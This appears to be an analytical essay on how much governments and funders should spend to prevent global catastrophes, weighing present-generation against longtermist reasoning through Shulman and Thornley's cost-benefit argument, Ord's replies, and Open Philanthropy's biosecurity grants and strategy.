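Beckstead had argued that people who care about the long future should also work on catastrophes that leave survivors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care only about those alive today should want far more spending on the risks that worry longtermists. The working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a member of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. They posted their argument on the EA Forum in March 2023, and it later became a chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

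Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They also think longtermists should make this their goal in politics. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Shulman and Thornley argue that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

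This style of argument predates 2023. Shulman and Thornley cite as precedents Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophe and a 2015 paper by Seth Baum, who argued that the case for confronting such threats doesn't depend on concern for the far future. Arguments based on the present generation had therefore already been published when Beckstead wrote his post.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the total risk is 17%. A constant risk of 1.85% per decade gives the same total over a century. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, an American's chance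 of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then put together a package of measures for the United States that would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. About $176 billion would pay for the Biden administration's pandemic plans. Another $122 billion would go to a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear and AI measures would get up to $10 billion each, and the Biological Weapons Convention a little under $1 billion.

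Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They reach this number by judgment, without a model. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in every thousand.

Shulman and Thornley price the benefit using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to avoid one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. American agencies mostly estimate it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley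 use the bottom of the range.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

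Each person would pay about $1,200 to lower their chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,800. The package passes the cost-benefit test even if only living Americans count, though not by a wide margin. Some analysts instead put a dollar value on each year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion. At the older threshold of $50,000, it would be half that, and the package as a whole would fail.

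Several of the assumptions are deliberately conservative, though. The government pays everything up front, the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and the discount rate is the highest that US agencies use. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the $400 billion cost. With the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate as well, the benefits rise to 20 times the cost.

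### What the 17% counts

For AI and pandemics, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, not the chance that 5 billion people die. A pandemic that kills 6 billion people and leaves a civilisation that recovers would meet Shulman and Thornley's definition, but it isn't counted in Ord's 3%. They acknowledge that this makes the 17% too low.

Other parts of the figure may be too high. Ord's 10% for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could include AI takeovers that leave most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley count every case as at least 5 billion deaths. Ord's figure also omits AI disasters that kill billions but from which humanity recovers, so it could be too low or too high for their purpose. For nuclear war, they use Ord's estimate for a full-scale war, whether or not humanity recovers, and assume that it would kill at least 5 billion people. Rodriguez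 estimated that famine after a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia would kill 5.5 billion in expectation. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions.

So the borrowed figure biases the result downwards for pandemics, while for the total I don't think the direction is clear.

The table does not use the 17% figure. The benefit comes entirely from the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, and the 17% only makes that cut look modest, at about one eighteenth of the decade's risk. The cut looks larger on the superforecasters' numbers. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity at 9%. The chance of one that kills 5 billion should fall between the two, which works out at roughly 0.13% to 1.2% a decade. The package would then have to eliminate between a twelfth and three quarters of the decade's risk.

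### How the ranking changes

In a world of 9 billion people, extinction would kill at most 9/5 as many people as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths should therefore prioritise the smaller catastrophe if it is about twice as likely as extinction. A longtermist who expects 1,000 billion future lives and thinks the survivors have a 1% chance of never recovering would consider extinction 67 times as bad, and should therefore prioritise the smaller catastrophe only if it is more than 67 times as likely.

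Nuclear war shows the difference best. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Dividing his two numbers implies a 2% chance of non-recovery after such a war, which is a cleaner estimate than the earlier one based on mixed sources. The risks in Shulman and Thornley's calculation add up to 18 percentage points, and nuclear war accounts for 5 of them, or 28%. If only existential catastrophes count, it accounts for 0.1 of 13.1 points, or less than 1%.

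Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government with the same budget would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics. They add, however, that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes and could change the character of the societies that shape the future. Both possibilities raise the longtermist share above 1%, but nobody has worked out by how much.

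### Why support for the package reveals little

About 94% of the $320 billion is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley can justify that part without counting the risk of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. Cutting that risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, while the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. The benefit only narrowly exceeds the cost, but the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

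An organisation could therefore support nearly the whole package out of concern about COVID-scale outbreaks, pandemics that kill billions, or extinction. An observer couldn't infer from that support which of these risks motivated it.

Making this argument is poor evidence of whether someone is a longtermist. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to argue, in private as well as in public, for policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on the preferences of people alive today. They don't ask anyone to give up longtermism. Someone who followed their advice would lobby for the same policies as a person who cared only about the present generation.

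### Ord's objections

Ord replied at length on the EA Forum. He liked the project and agreed that concern for people alive today could justify substantial government spending on existential risk, but he doubted that the numbers were good enough.

One problem is that the calculation depends on the size and wealth of the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people, and Ord put the British government's value of a statistical life at £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. He concluded that the package's costs would exceed its benefits there by a factor of about 25. That overstates the gap, because the American calculation uses the low figure of $7 million and starts with benefits 1.6 times the costs, so British costs would be about nine times the benefits. But even on Shulman and Thornley's most favourable assumptions, which give an American benefit-cost ratio of 20, dividing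 by 25 leaves a British ratio of 0.8.

Thornley replied that countries could form a coalition and share the cost. Ord said that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that the argument becomes weaker if it relies on them. Thornley offered the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a reason for optimism. On one account, the United States would have benefited from acting even alone, and would have benefited more if others joined.

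Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysts look at each extra dollar, not at the average for a package. If the package as a whole barely passes, some of its parts probably fail. Shulman and Thornley don't break it down, but their costs and Ord's risk estimates allow a rough version:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Cut in the decade's risk needed to break even | As a share of the risk from that source |
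|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.046 points | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

If COVID-scale outbreaks don't count, the pandemic measures have a demanding target, so Ord's objection has some force there. AI safety has the easiest test of the three, since it would pay for itself by preventing one catastrophe in about 65,000 of those imagined worlds. Nobody knows whether $10 billion would achieve even that, and Ord also objected that government analysts usually frown on speculative estimates that drive large spending decisions. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but noted that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. He also wrote a new paragraph with less conservative figures in response to the discussion.

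The rest of the exchange was about morality and politics. Ord denied that longtermism leads to extreme sacrifices. He said that a longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up, and that under his Burkean argument from past generations, extinction is especially bad but preventing it doesn't demand unlimited spending. Thornley said he was criticising the best-known argument for longtermism, which appeals to the enormous number of future people. He thought the alternatives might well avoid the problem, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy.

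Ord was also uneasy about the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He said that politicians sometimes lead voters where they don't yet want to go, and that people admire them for it, as with the ending of slavery. Thornley did not object to advocacy on behalf of future people, only to governments going far beyond what the public is willing to pay.

Finally, Ord warned that cost-benefit arguments bore or even repel many voters and politicians. Thornley replied that he was proposing a rule about which policies to support, and that longtermist arguments were welcome if they helped to get those policies funded. So an organisation could follow the rule and still talk mainly about extinction in public.

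### Pricing mass death one life at a time

Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, takes the same approach to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and arrives at much larger sums. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones models people who choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to reduce a one-off extinction risk about ten years away. In his central case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year.

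Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, nearly sixty times the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package would cost. But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. Including one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%. The best amount therefore depends at least as much on whether the spending works as on the moral weight given to future people.

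Both calculations treat the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) doubts that this matches what societies are willing to pay. She compares AI with asteroids, which can also kill on any scale from a city to a species. On her rough figures, the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the chance of losing its population over a decade by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at $0.75 million each. At that price, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only about $69 billion after discounting.

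I would not rely much on the $0.75 million figure. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the risk and assumes that a given amount of money always buys the same reduction. She says that other assumptions would raise the implied value. The figure also reflects what the government did, which is a poor guide to what it should do. She suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may be bad at judging tiny probabilities. Some countries may also leave others to pay.

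Parfit's objection would run the other way: adding up deaths makes extinction too cheap.

### Refuges and other disagreements

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for measures that do almost nothing for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, large, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save at most a small fraction of the population, so it would fail ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A longtermist government would build refuges anyway, because even a small group of survivors might be enough for humanity to recover.

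Shulman and Thornley do justify spending on refuges by counting what citizens would pay to support their moral commitments. American agencies have sometimes done this. The Department of Justice, for instance, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If the average American would give $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to support this cause, and think governments should then spend what the public is willing to pay.

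That reason doesn't apply to private funders. If a private funder pays for a refuge that would save very few people now alive, it is probably thinking about the future. A funder's response to requests from refuge and food-resilience projects is therefore better evidence of its concern for the future than its support for wastewater monitoring. The evidence is weaker for some refuges because, as a commenter in the forum discussion pointed out, turning an island into a refuge also protects everyone who already lives there.

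The two views can also lead to different conclusions about slowing down technology. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new medicines and longer lives. Jones cites his earlier finding that, if AI reduces mortality, a person who counts only present lives may accept a fairly large risk of extinction for that benefit. Delaying AI because of a very small risk is therefore easier to justify on the longtermist view. If the risk is large and the medical benefits are small, both views support delay.

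Private donors also have options that a government spending for its own citizens does not. Another participant in the discussion observed that a donor who values only present lives might do better to fund GiveWell's recommended charities. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, so the $400 billion package costs about $80,000 per life saved worldwide. A forum summary of a related chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, gives about $5,000 per life for anti-malarial bed nets. The package as a whole therefore looks like a poor purchase for such a donor, even though it is a good one for the American government. The AI measures alone could match the nets if they removed about 4% of the decade's AI risk, which may be achievable.

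If governments adopted the policy, Shulman and Thornley expect that little existential risk reduction would be left for longtermists to fund, because the best measures would already have money and additional ones would overlap with them. They give the example of two measures that each halve the risk from engineered pathogens. If that risk starts at 1%, the first measure removes half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter. The second measure does less, but a quarter of a point is still a great deal to someone who expects trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley haven't quantified their judgement that the policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist one.

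Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask what a longtermist donor should do if governments already spend optimally on protecting current lives. Extinction then deserves priority over other catastrophes only if populations recover from the others. Two of the three standard population models they examine do not guarantee recovery. If a war destroys half the people and half the capital, for example, the survivors' wages and wealth per head stay the same, so they have no economic reason to have more children. The population may stay at half of what it would have been. This gives longtermists another reason to care about catastrophes with survivors, though it differs somewhat from Beckstead's worry because a smaller civilisation could still flourish.

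### Has anyone adopted the method?

It is unclear whether any government or AI safety organisation has used Shulman and Thornley's rule to set a budget. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so procedures for this kind of analysis already exist. The closest thing to a catastrophe policy in their chapter is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which reached the US Senate's calendar in late 2022, before they posted the chapter. The Act would have required a committee and a detailed assessment of the risks, but the assessment would not have committed anyone to fund measures that pass a cost-benefit test.

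Actual spending was far below the $30 billion a year in the package Shulman and Thornley recommend. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new money. In September 2025 Chevalier reported that Congress and the President had kept up spending on planetary defence in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

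Shulman's role as an adviser connects the proposal to Open Philanthropy, but the paper is about how governments should spend. Open Philanthropy's own funding decisions are better evidence of what it thought it was preventing.

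## Biosecurity grants: which pandemics the money is meant to stop

Open Philanthropy began working on biosecurity in 2015. In a 2017 talk on the EA Forum, Claire Zabel, a member of its staff, said the programme was about anything that could threaten the long-term flourishing of civilisation. She thought this would take something worse than either world war or the 1918 influenza, killing hundreds of millions or even billions of people. She called Ebola and Zika "unbelievably tragic" but said the evidence didn't suggest that they could bring down civilisation, and she did not expect the programme to focus on outbreaks of that size.

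The catastrophes Zabel describes range from Beckstead's Level 1 to extinction, so the programme covered catastrophes with survivors early on. The reason was longtermist. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) described the work as part of an effort to make the long-term future good, "as opposed to focusing primarily on efforts to help people now". Open Philanthropy had other programmes for helping people now, including global health. Some biosecurity specialists worried that such speculative concerns would draw money away from people who were already suffering, which Zabel called very reasonable.

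The funder described the programme differently to the public. In February 2017, Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* quoted its view that natural pandemics were "one of the biggest current risks to global welfare and stability". Open Philanthropy's introduction to the programme, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, still included this view after COVID-19. Zabel, however, considered natural pandemics a low risk and ranked them below laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Jaime Yassif, the programme officer in charge of the grants, also emphasised new pathogens in a 2017 commentary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quotes her as saying that such pathogens, especially ones engineered in the coming decades, "pose a particularly acute global catastrophic risk".

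The two accounts are compatible. In an early review, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat, but that new biotechnology could lead to greater risks later. Which threat a funder prioritises depends partly on how far ahead it looks. The current introduction, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, warns of biological risks that could derail centuries of progress or even cause human extinction. The public description has therefore moved towards extinction, the opposite of what we would expect if the funder's reasons had shifted towards concern for people alive today.

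The term "global catastrophic biological risk" leaves open which events count. Johns Hopkins scholars' 2017 working definition requires a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control, but sets no minimum number of deaths. *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), a comment on that definition, stressed consequences that last for generations. It added that extinction or permanent collapse would put thousands of future generations at stake.

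### The cost of a year of life, with and without the future

Andrew Snyder-Beattie now heads the programme. In the same year as that comment, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the cost of guarding against small biological attacks with the cost of guarding against extinction. They considered one measure, bringing every country's health systems up to minimum international standards, and estimated that it would cost $250 billion over a century. Their formula is

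$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

where *C* is the cost, *N* is the expected number of events in a century, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each event and *R* is the share of the risk that the spending removes. They assumed that better health systems would remove 20% of the risk from smaller attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, since an attacker bent on extinction would probably plan around medicine. For an attack that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people once a century, the result is $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year.

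For extinction, they set *L* at $10^{16}$ life-years, roughly the total for a population of 10 billion over the next 1.6 million years. They had no past extinctions to count, so they estimated *N* in three ways: from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, from the risk of pandemics caused by research on dangerous pathogens, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, applies their formula to 7 billion people who each lose 50 years of life.

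| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, counting future lives | With a 5% discount rate | Counting only people alive when it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 | $3,600 to $143,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million | $0.9 million to $45 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 | $0.5 million to $1.4 million |

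If future lives are counted, guarding against extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as guarding against small attacks, whichever risk estimate is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the discount rate to represent policymakers with short horizons. They conclude that even these policymakers should put preventing the worst cases ahead of preventing small attacks, though on the two lower risk estimates basic healthcare would be more cost-effective than either.

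Their discounting shrinks costs as well as benefits, and it still gives some weight to people born later. The last column is a simpler test of the present-generation view, and it is less favourable to extinction work. Extinction work is clearly better than preventing an attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people only if the survey is right. If we extrapolate from past attacks and wars instead, the two cost about the same.

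Millett and Snyder-Beattie define a global catastrophe as one that kills 100 million people. They don't calculate the cost of preventing one, but their extrapolation makes it possible to do so. In their data on terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. Assuming one attack a year, the chance of an attack killing more than 100 million people is 1% per century. If better health systems remove 1% of that risk, each life-year saved costs $500,000, almost exactly the lowest figure for extinction in the last column of the same row.

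One would expect this rough equality from a present-generation view. A longtermist who is sure that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophes would see preventing extinction, at $18 per life-year, as about 28,000 times as cost-effective as preventing them. But if one in a hundred of these smaller catastrophes permanently ended humanity's prospects, preventing them would cost about $25 per life-year, and the longtermist would also regard the two as nearly equal. One in a hundred seems high, though, for an event that kills little more than 1% of people.

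The result also depends on whether ordinary medicine works. If health systems could remove 20% of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for smaller attacks, each life-year saved would cost $25,000. A funder concerned only with the present generation would then give preventing the smaller catastrophe a much higher priority than preventing extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call all these figures initial guesses. In the pathogen-research estimate, they assume that one pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also think their historical models are conservative because the models leave out future technology. The blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* belongs to a series that argues the risk is overestimated. Many leading effective altruists put the chance of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 between 1% and 3.3%, which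 the series argues is too high. It gives a dozen preliminary reasons for doubt and argues that the effective altruists' case does not overcome them.

### What the grants paid for

Coefficient Giving has made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, by its own count. Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists another 16 grants, worth over $36 million, under a separate science programme meant to help "prevent the next pandemic". Jaime Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million of grants while at Open Philanthropy, according to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the security organisation she later joined.

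The table classifies nine large grants by the kind of event they guard against: ordinary epidemics, pandemics that kill millions, or threats to civilisation. The classification is a judgement based on each grant's title and stated purpose. The details of the 2019 grant come from *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. The amounts of the other grants come from Open Philanthropy's grants database.

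| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) | $19.5 million | Biosecurity, global health security and global catastrophic risks | All three |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017) | $16 million | Policy research, including neglected work on global catastrophic risks | Pandemics that kill millions; threats to civilisation |
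| Council on Strategic Risks | $6.5 million | Fellowships, policy and running costs | Unclear |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (2017) | $6 million | Its biosecurity programme | Unclear |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.1 million | General support | Unclear |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) | $4.6 million | General support | Unclear |
| SecureBio | $4 million | General support | Pandemics that kill millions; threats to civilisation |
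| KU Leuven | $3.6 million | Influenza antivirals | Ordinary epidemics; pandemics that kill millions |
| SecureBio | $3.4 million | Nucleic Acid Observatory, which watches for new pathogens | Pandemics that kill millions; threats to civilisation |

None of the nine grants is only for ordinary epidemics or only for threats to civilisation. Most of the money pays for institutions, and a think tank that helps a government prepare for the next influenza pandemic can also help it prepare for something much worse. Open Philanthropy explained the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant by saying that it saw little independent policy research on pandemics, and little to no recent work on global catastrophic risks in particular.

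Later grants follow the same pattern. The database includes a run of 24 biosecurity grants from 2023 to early 2025, totalling $32 million. Four grants, to the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Bipartisan Commission and SecureBio, make up 63% of that sum. Antiviral drugs account for 12% and early detection for another 12%. Only about 5% went to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on protective equipment and clean air, and to a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects occupied rooms.

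Open Philanthropy's smaller drug grants are better evidence of its priorities. It gave about $3.4 million across its programmes for work on henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah. These viruses are often deadly but have so far caused only small outbreaks, so a funder that chose its targets by current deaths would probably not start with them. The grants make more sense as a precaution against a future pandemic, although the aim could still be to protect people alive today.

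### Why Snyder-Beattie starts with respirators

Snyder-Beattie set out his reasoning in two forum posts that seem to date from late 2025 or 2026. In the first, he attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology. He argues that natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing everybody doesn't help them spread. Humanity has also lived with natural disease for hundreds of thousands of years.

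He has come to think that even an exotic pathogen would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. He expects most existential risk to be indirect. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild industrial civilisation, or AI systems might use biological weapons while trying to take over. He and Millett had already allowed for indirect effects in one of the 2017 models, where they assumed that one in ten attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects.

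The head of the programme worries mostly about events that leave survivors, at least at first. His stated reason for worrying about the virus is that the survivors might never rebuild, which was also Beckstead's reason in 2015, so his focus on such events doesn't mean he has adopted a present-generation view.

He says his breakdown of the risk would look fairly similar for any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people, though he is less confident about it. Below that level, natural outbreaks account for more of the risk, and a natural influenza pandemic could easily kill between 1 and 10 million. If he is right, a funder concerned about 2 billion deaths and one concerned about extinction should expect much the same kinds of pathogen and sources.

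He puts more than 95% of the risk on attacks that infect humans and less than 5% on attacks on agriculture. Air is the hardest route of infection to block, since water, food and surfaces are relatively easy to make safe. Respirators and air filters, unlike most vaccines, work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

In the second post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, he turns to prevention. Leaving aside AI systems that act on their own, he thinks most of the risk comes from terrorists and other non-state groups, and only about 5% from accidents by well-intentioned scientists. He therefore favours screening orders for synthetic DNA, safeguards on AI models, and more government intelligence work. He says this breakdown rests on "vibes and heuristics" and that he is far less certain of it than of what he wrote in the first post. A funder focused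 on the present generation who accepted the breakdown would have no moral reason to choose different measures.

### Influenza

Seasonal influenza is a good test of the priority on engineered pathogens, because it kills many people every year but doesn't threaten civilisation. On Snyder-Beattie's rough figure of half a million deaths a year, it would kill 39 million people between 2022 and 2100. The expected toll of an extinction-level pandemic over the same period depends on whose forecast from the 2022 tournament one uses:

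| Forecast of extinction from a pathogen by 2100 | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | With 1,000 billion future lives added |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.012% | 1 million | 121 million |
| Biorisk experts, 1.01% | 81 million | 10 billion |

On the superforecasters' figure, a present-generation funder should worry more about seasonal influenza, and a longtermist should worry more about extinction. On the experts' figure, both should put extinction first. In an interview in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie put the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% "in our lifetimes". He could therefore rank engineered pandemics above influenza without giving any weight to future generations. (The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics with survivors, which would strengthen his ranking, and the cost of preventing each kind of death.)

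The funder has paid for influenza work, including the KU Leuven grant, $1 million to the company Eradivir for an antiviral drug, and an attempt to develop a universal vaccine in the biochemist David Baker's laboratory. Zabel justified the vaccine grant in 2018 by saying that influenza kills lots of people every year and might mutate into something much deadlier. The first reason alone would be enough for a funder focused on the present generation.

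### Vaccines

Vaccines and drugs were a larger part of the earlier strategy. In her 2017 talk, Zabel listed medical countermeasures among the programme's goals and thought that stockpiling them would leave the world much better prepared. A review by Open Philanthropy (2018) focused on research into vaccines and treatments for viruses. Zabel reported afterwards that Open Philanthropy's science staff had found few hard scientific barriers to making vaccines very quickly.

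Snyder-Beattie now ranks vaccines behind physical protection. He fears that even a vaccine against all coronaviruses might be hopelessly narrow if a determined attacker could choose another pathogen. He still calls developing specific vaccines critically important, but he thinks much of that work can wait until a crisis, when there will be more money and better information, whereas respirators have to be stockpiled beforehand.

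Whether a funder focused on people alive today would agree depends on how many of the expected deaths come from pandemics too large or too unfamiliar for vaccines to control in time. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a donor guide from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the worst pandemics outweigh many smaller ones combined. It concludes that the worst cases deserve priority "from many ethical perspectives", including those that place no special value on preventing extinction.

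The pattern in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is. If attacks become only three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, larger attacks account for more of the expected deaths. If that pattern continues up to 8 billion deaths and stops there, attacks that kill more than 100 million people account for about 89% of all expected deaths. A funder that wanted only to save as many living people as possible would concentrate on attacks of that size. If it accepted Snyder-Beattie's account of what such attacks would look like, it too would buy respirators first.

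But the calculation extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed few people or none, and it leaves out natural disease. COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths, which is below Snyder-Beattie's threshold, and vaccines are well suited to another pandemic like it. A funder focused on the present generation would have more reason to keep paying for vaccines, unless it thought that governments and drug companies were already doing enough.

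The Founders Pledge argument also doesn't single out extinction, since it implies that a pandemic that kills 7 billion people is nearly as important as one that kills 8 billion. The guide isn't fully independent of the programme either, because Snyder-Beattie was one of the guide's two external reviewers.

### Essential workers or everyone?

Snyder-Beattie used to think surviving the worst biological threats might require something like spacesuits and airlocks. Carl Shulman suggested in 2020 that AI might one day make the world rich enough to afford protection on that scale. Snyder-Beattie now believes existing respirators and good air filtration could protect a household even from the worst threats he considers. He thinks protecting tens of millions of people and essential workers might be feasible on today's philanthropic budgets.

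Suppose that a pandemic would otherwise kill all 8 billion people alive, and that respirators protect 50 million of them. If only those 50 million survive, the loss of present lives falls by 0.6%. On the longtermist count, which adds 1,000 billion future lives, the expected loss falls by 89%, assuming a 10% chance that the survivors never recover. If this were the whole plan, it would resemble the refuges that Shulman and Thornley thought would fail a cost-benefit test.

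Snyder-Beattie, however, asks whether protecting enough individuals would protect society as a whole. If respirators let power workers, farmers and lorry drivers keep working, billions of other people may be able to stay at home and survive. A funder focused on people alive today should find this attractive, because each respirator might save many lives besides the wearer's.

Snyder-Beattie would protect essential workers first, which fits either view, but the two views would differ over what to do next. A longtermist would see much less value in protecting more people than are needed to keep society running, while a present-generation funder would value protecting each additional person as much as the one before. In his own summary, Snyder-Beattie calls for cheap protective equipment and clean air everywhere, so he doesn't appear to want to stop at essential workers.

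### The 2026 call for proposals

In April 2026 the programme invited applications for new grants. When it announced the call to effective altruists, the team warned that advances in AI and biotechnology might increase existential risk. The *Request for Proposals* on Coefficient Giving's own website refers instead to "some of the biggest risks to humanity". The programme expected to direct more than $100 million during the year, equal to nearly two fifths of its published total of $260 million. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving as a whole directed over $1 billion in 2025 and planned to increase its funding significantly again.

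The call has four core areas: protective equipment and clean air, safeguards on technology, policy and advocacy, and building up the field. Suggested projects include stockpiles for key workers, air filters made from household textiles, and air purifiers for ordinary buildings. The programme lists medical countermeasures among the work it is "much less likely to fund". Even there, it wants methods that would work against many pathogens, including ones designed to evade them, so a drug for influenza alone would be unlikely to qualify.

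Coefficient Giving's call also gives lower priority to germicidal ultraviolet light, pathogen detection by genetic sequencing, and rapid diagnostics, which have obvious uses in ordinary outbreaks. Founders Pledge recommends the first two, along with vaccine and drug platforms that manufacturers can adapt quickly. It advises donors to prefer measures that bring near-term benefits and work against everything from natural pandemics to extinction-level ones. Coefficient Giving's ranking is some evidence against a move towards present-generation reasons, but not strong evidence, because the call doesn't explain the ranking. Other funders might already support the lower-ranked areas, or the team might think respirators would work better.

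The programme's focus on mirror bacteria shows most clearly what it still wants to prevent. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Snyder-Beattie considers them a possible exception to his view that direct extinction is unlikely, because in the worst case they could persist in soil and dust and infect anyone who went outside unprotected. He also considers creating them the only well-intentioned research project he has heard of that could cause a catastrophe without any malice. The programme has funded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to coordinate a response, and the call mentions mirror life or mirror bacteria under all four core areas.

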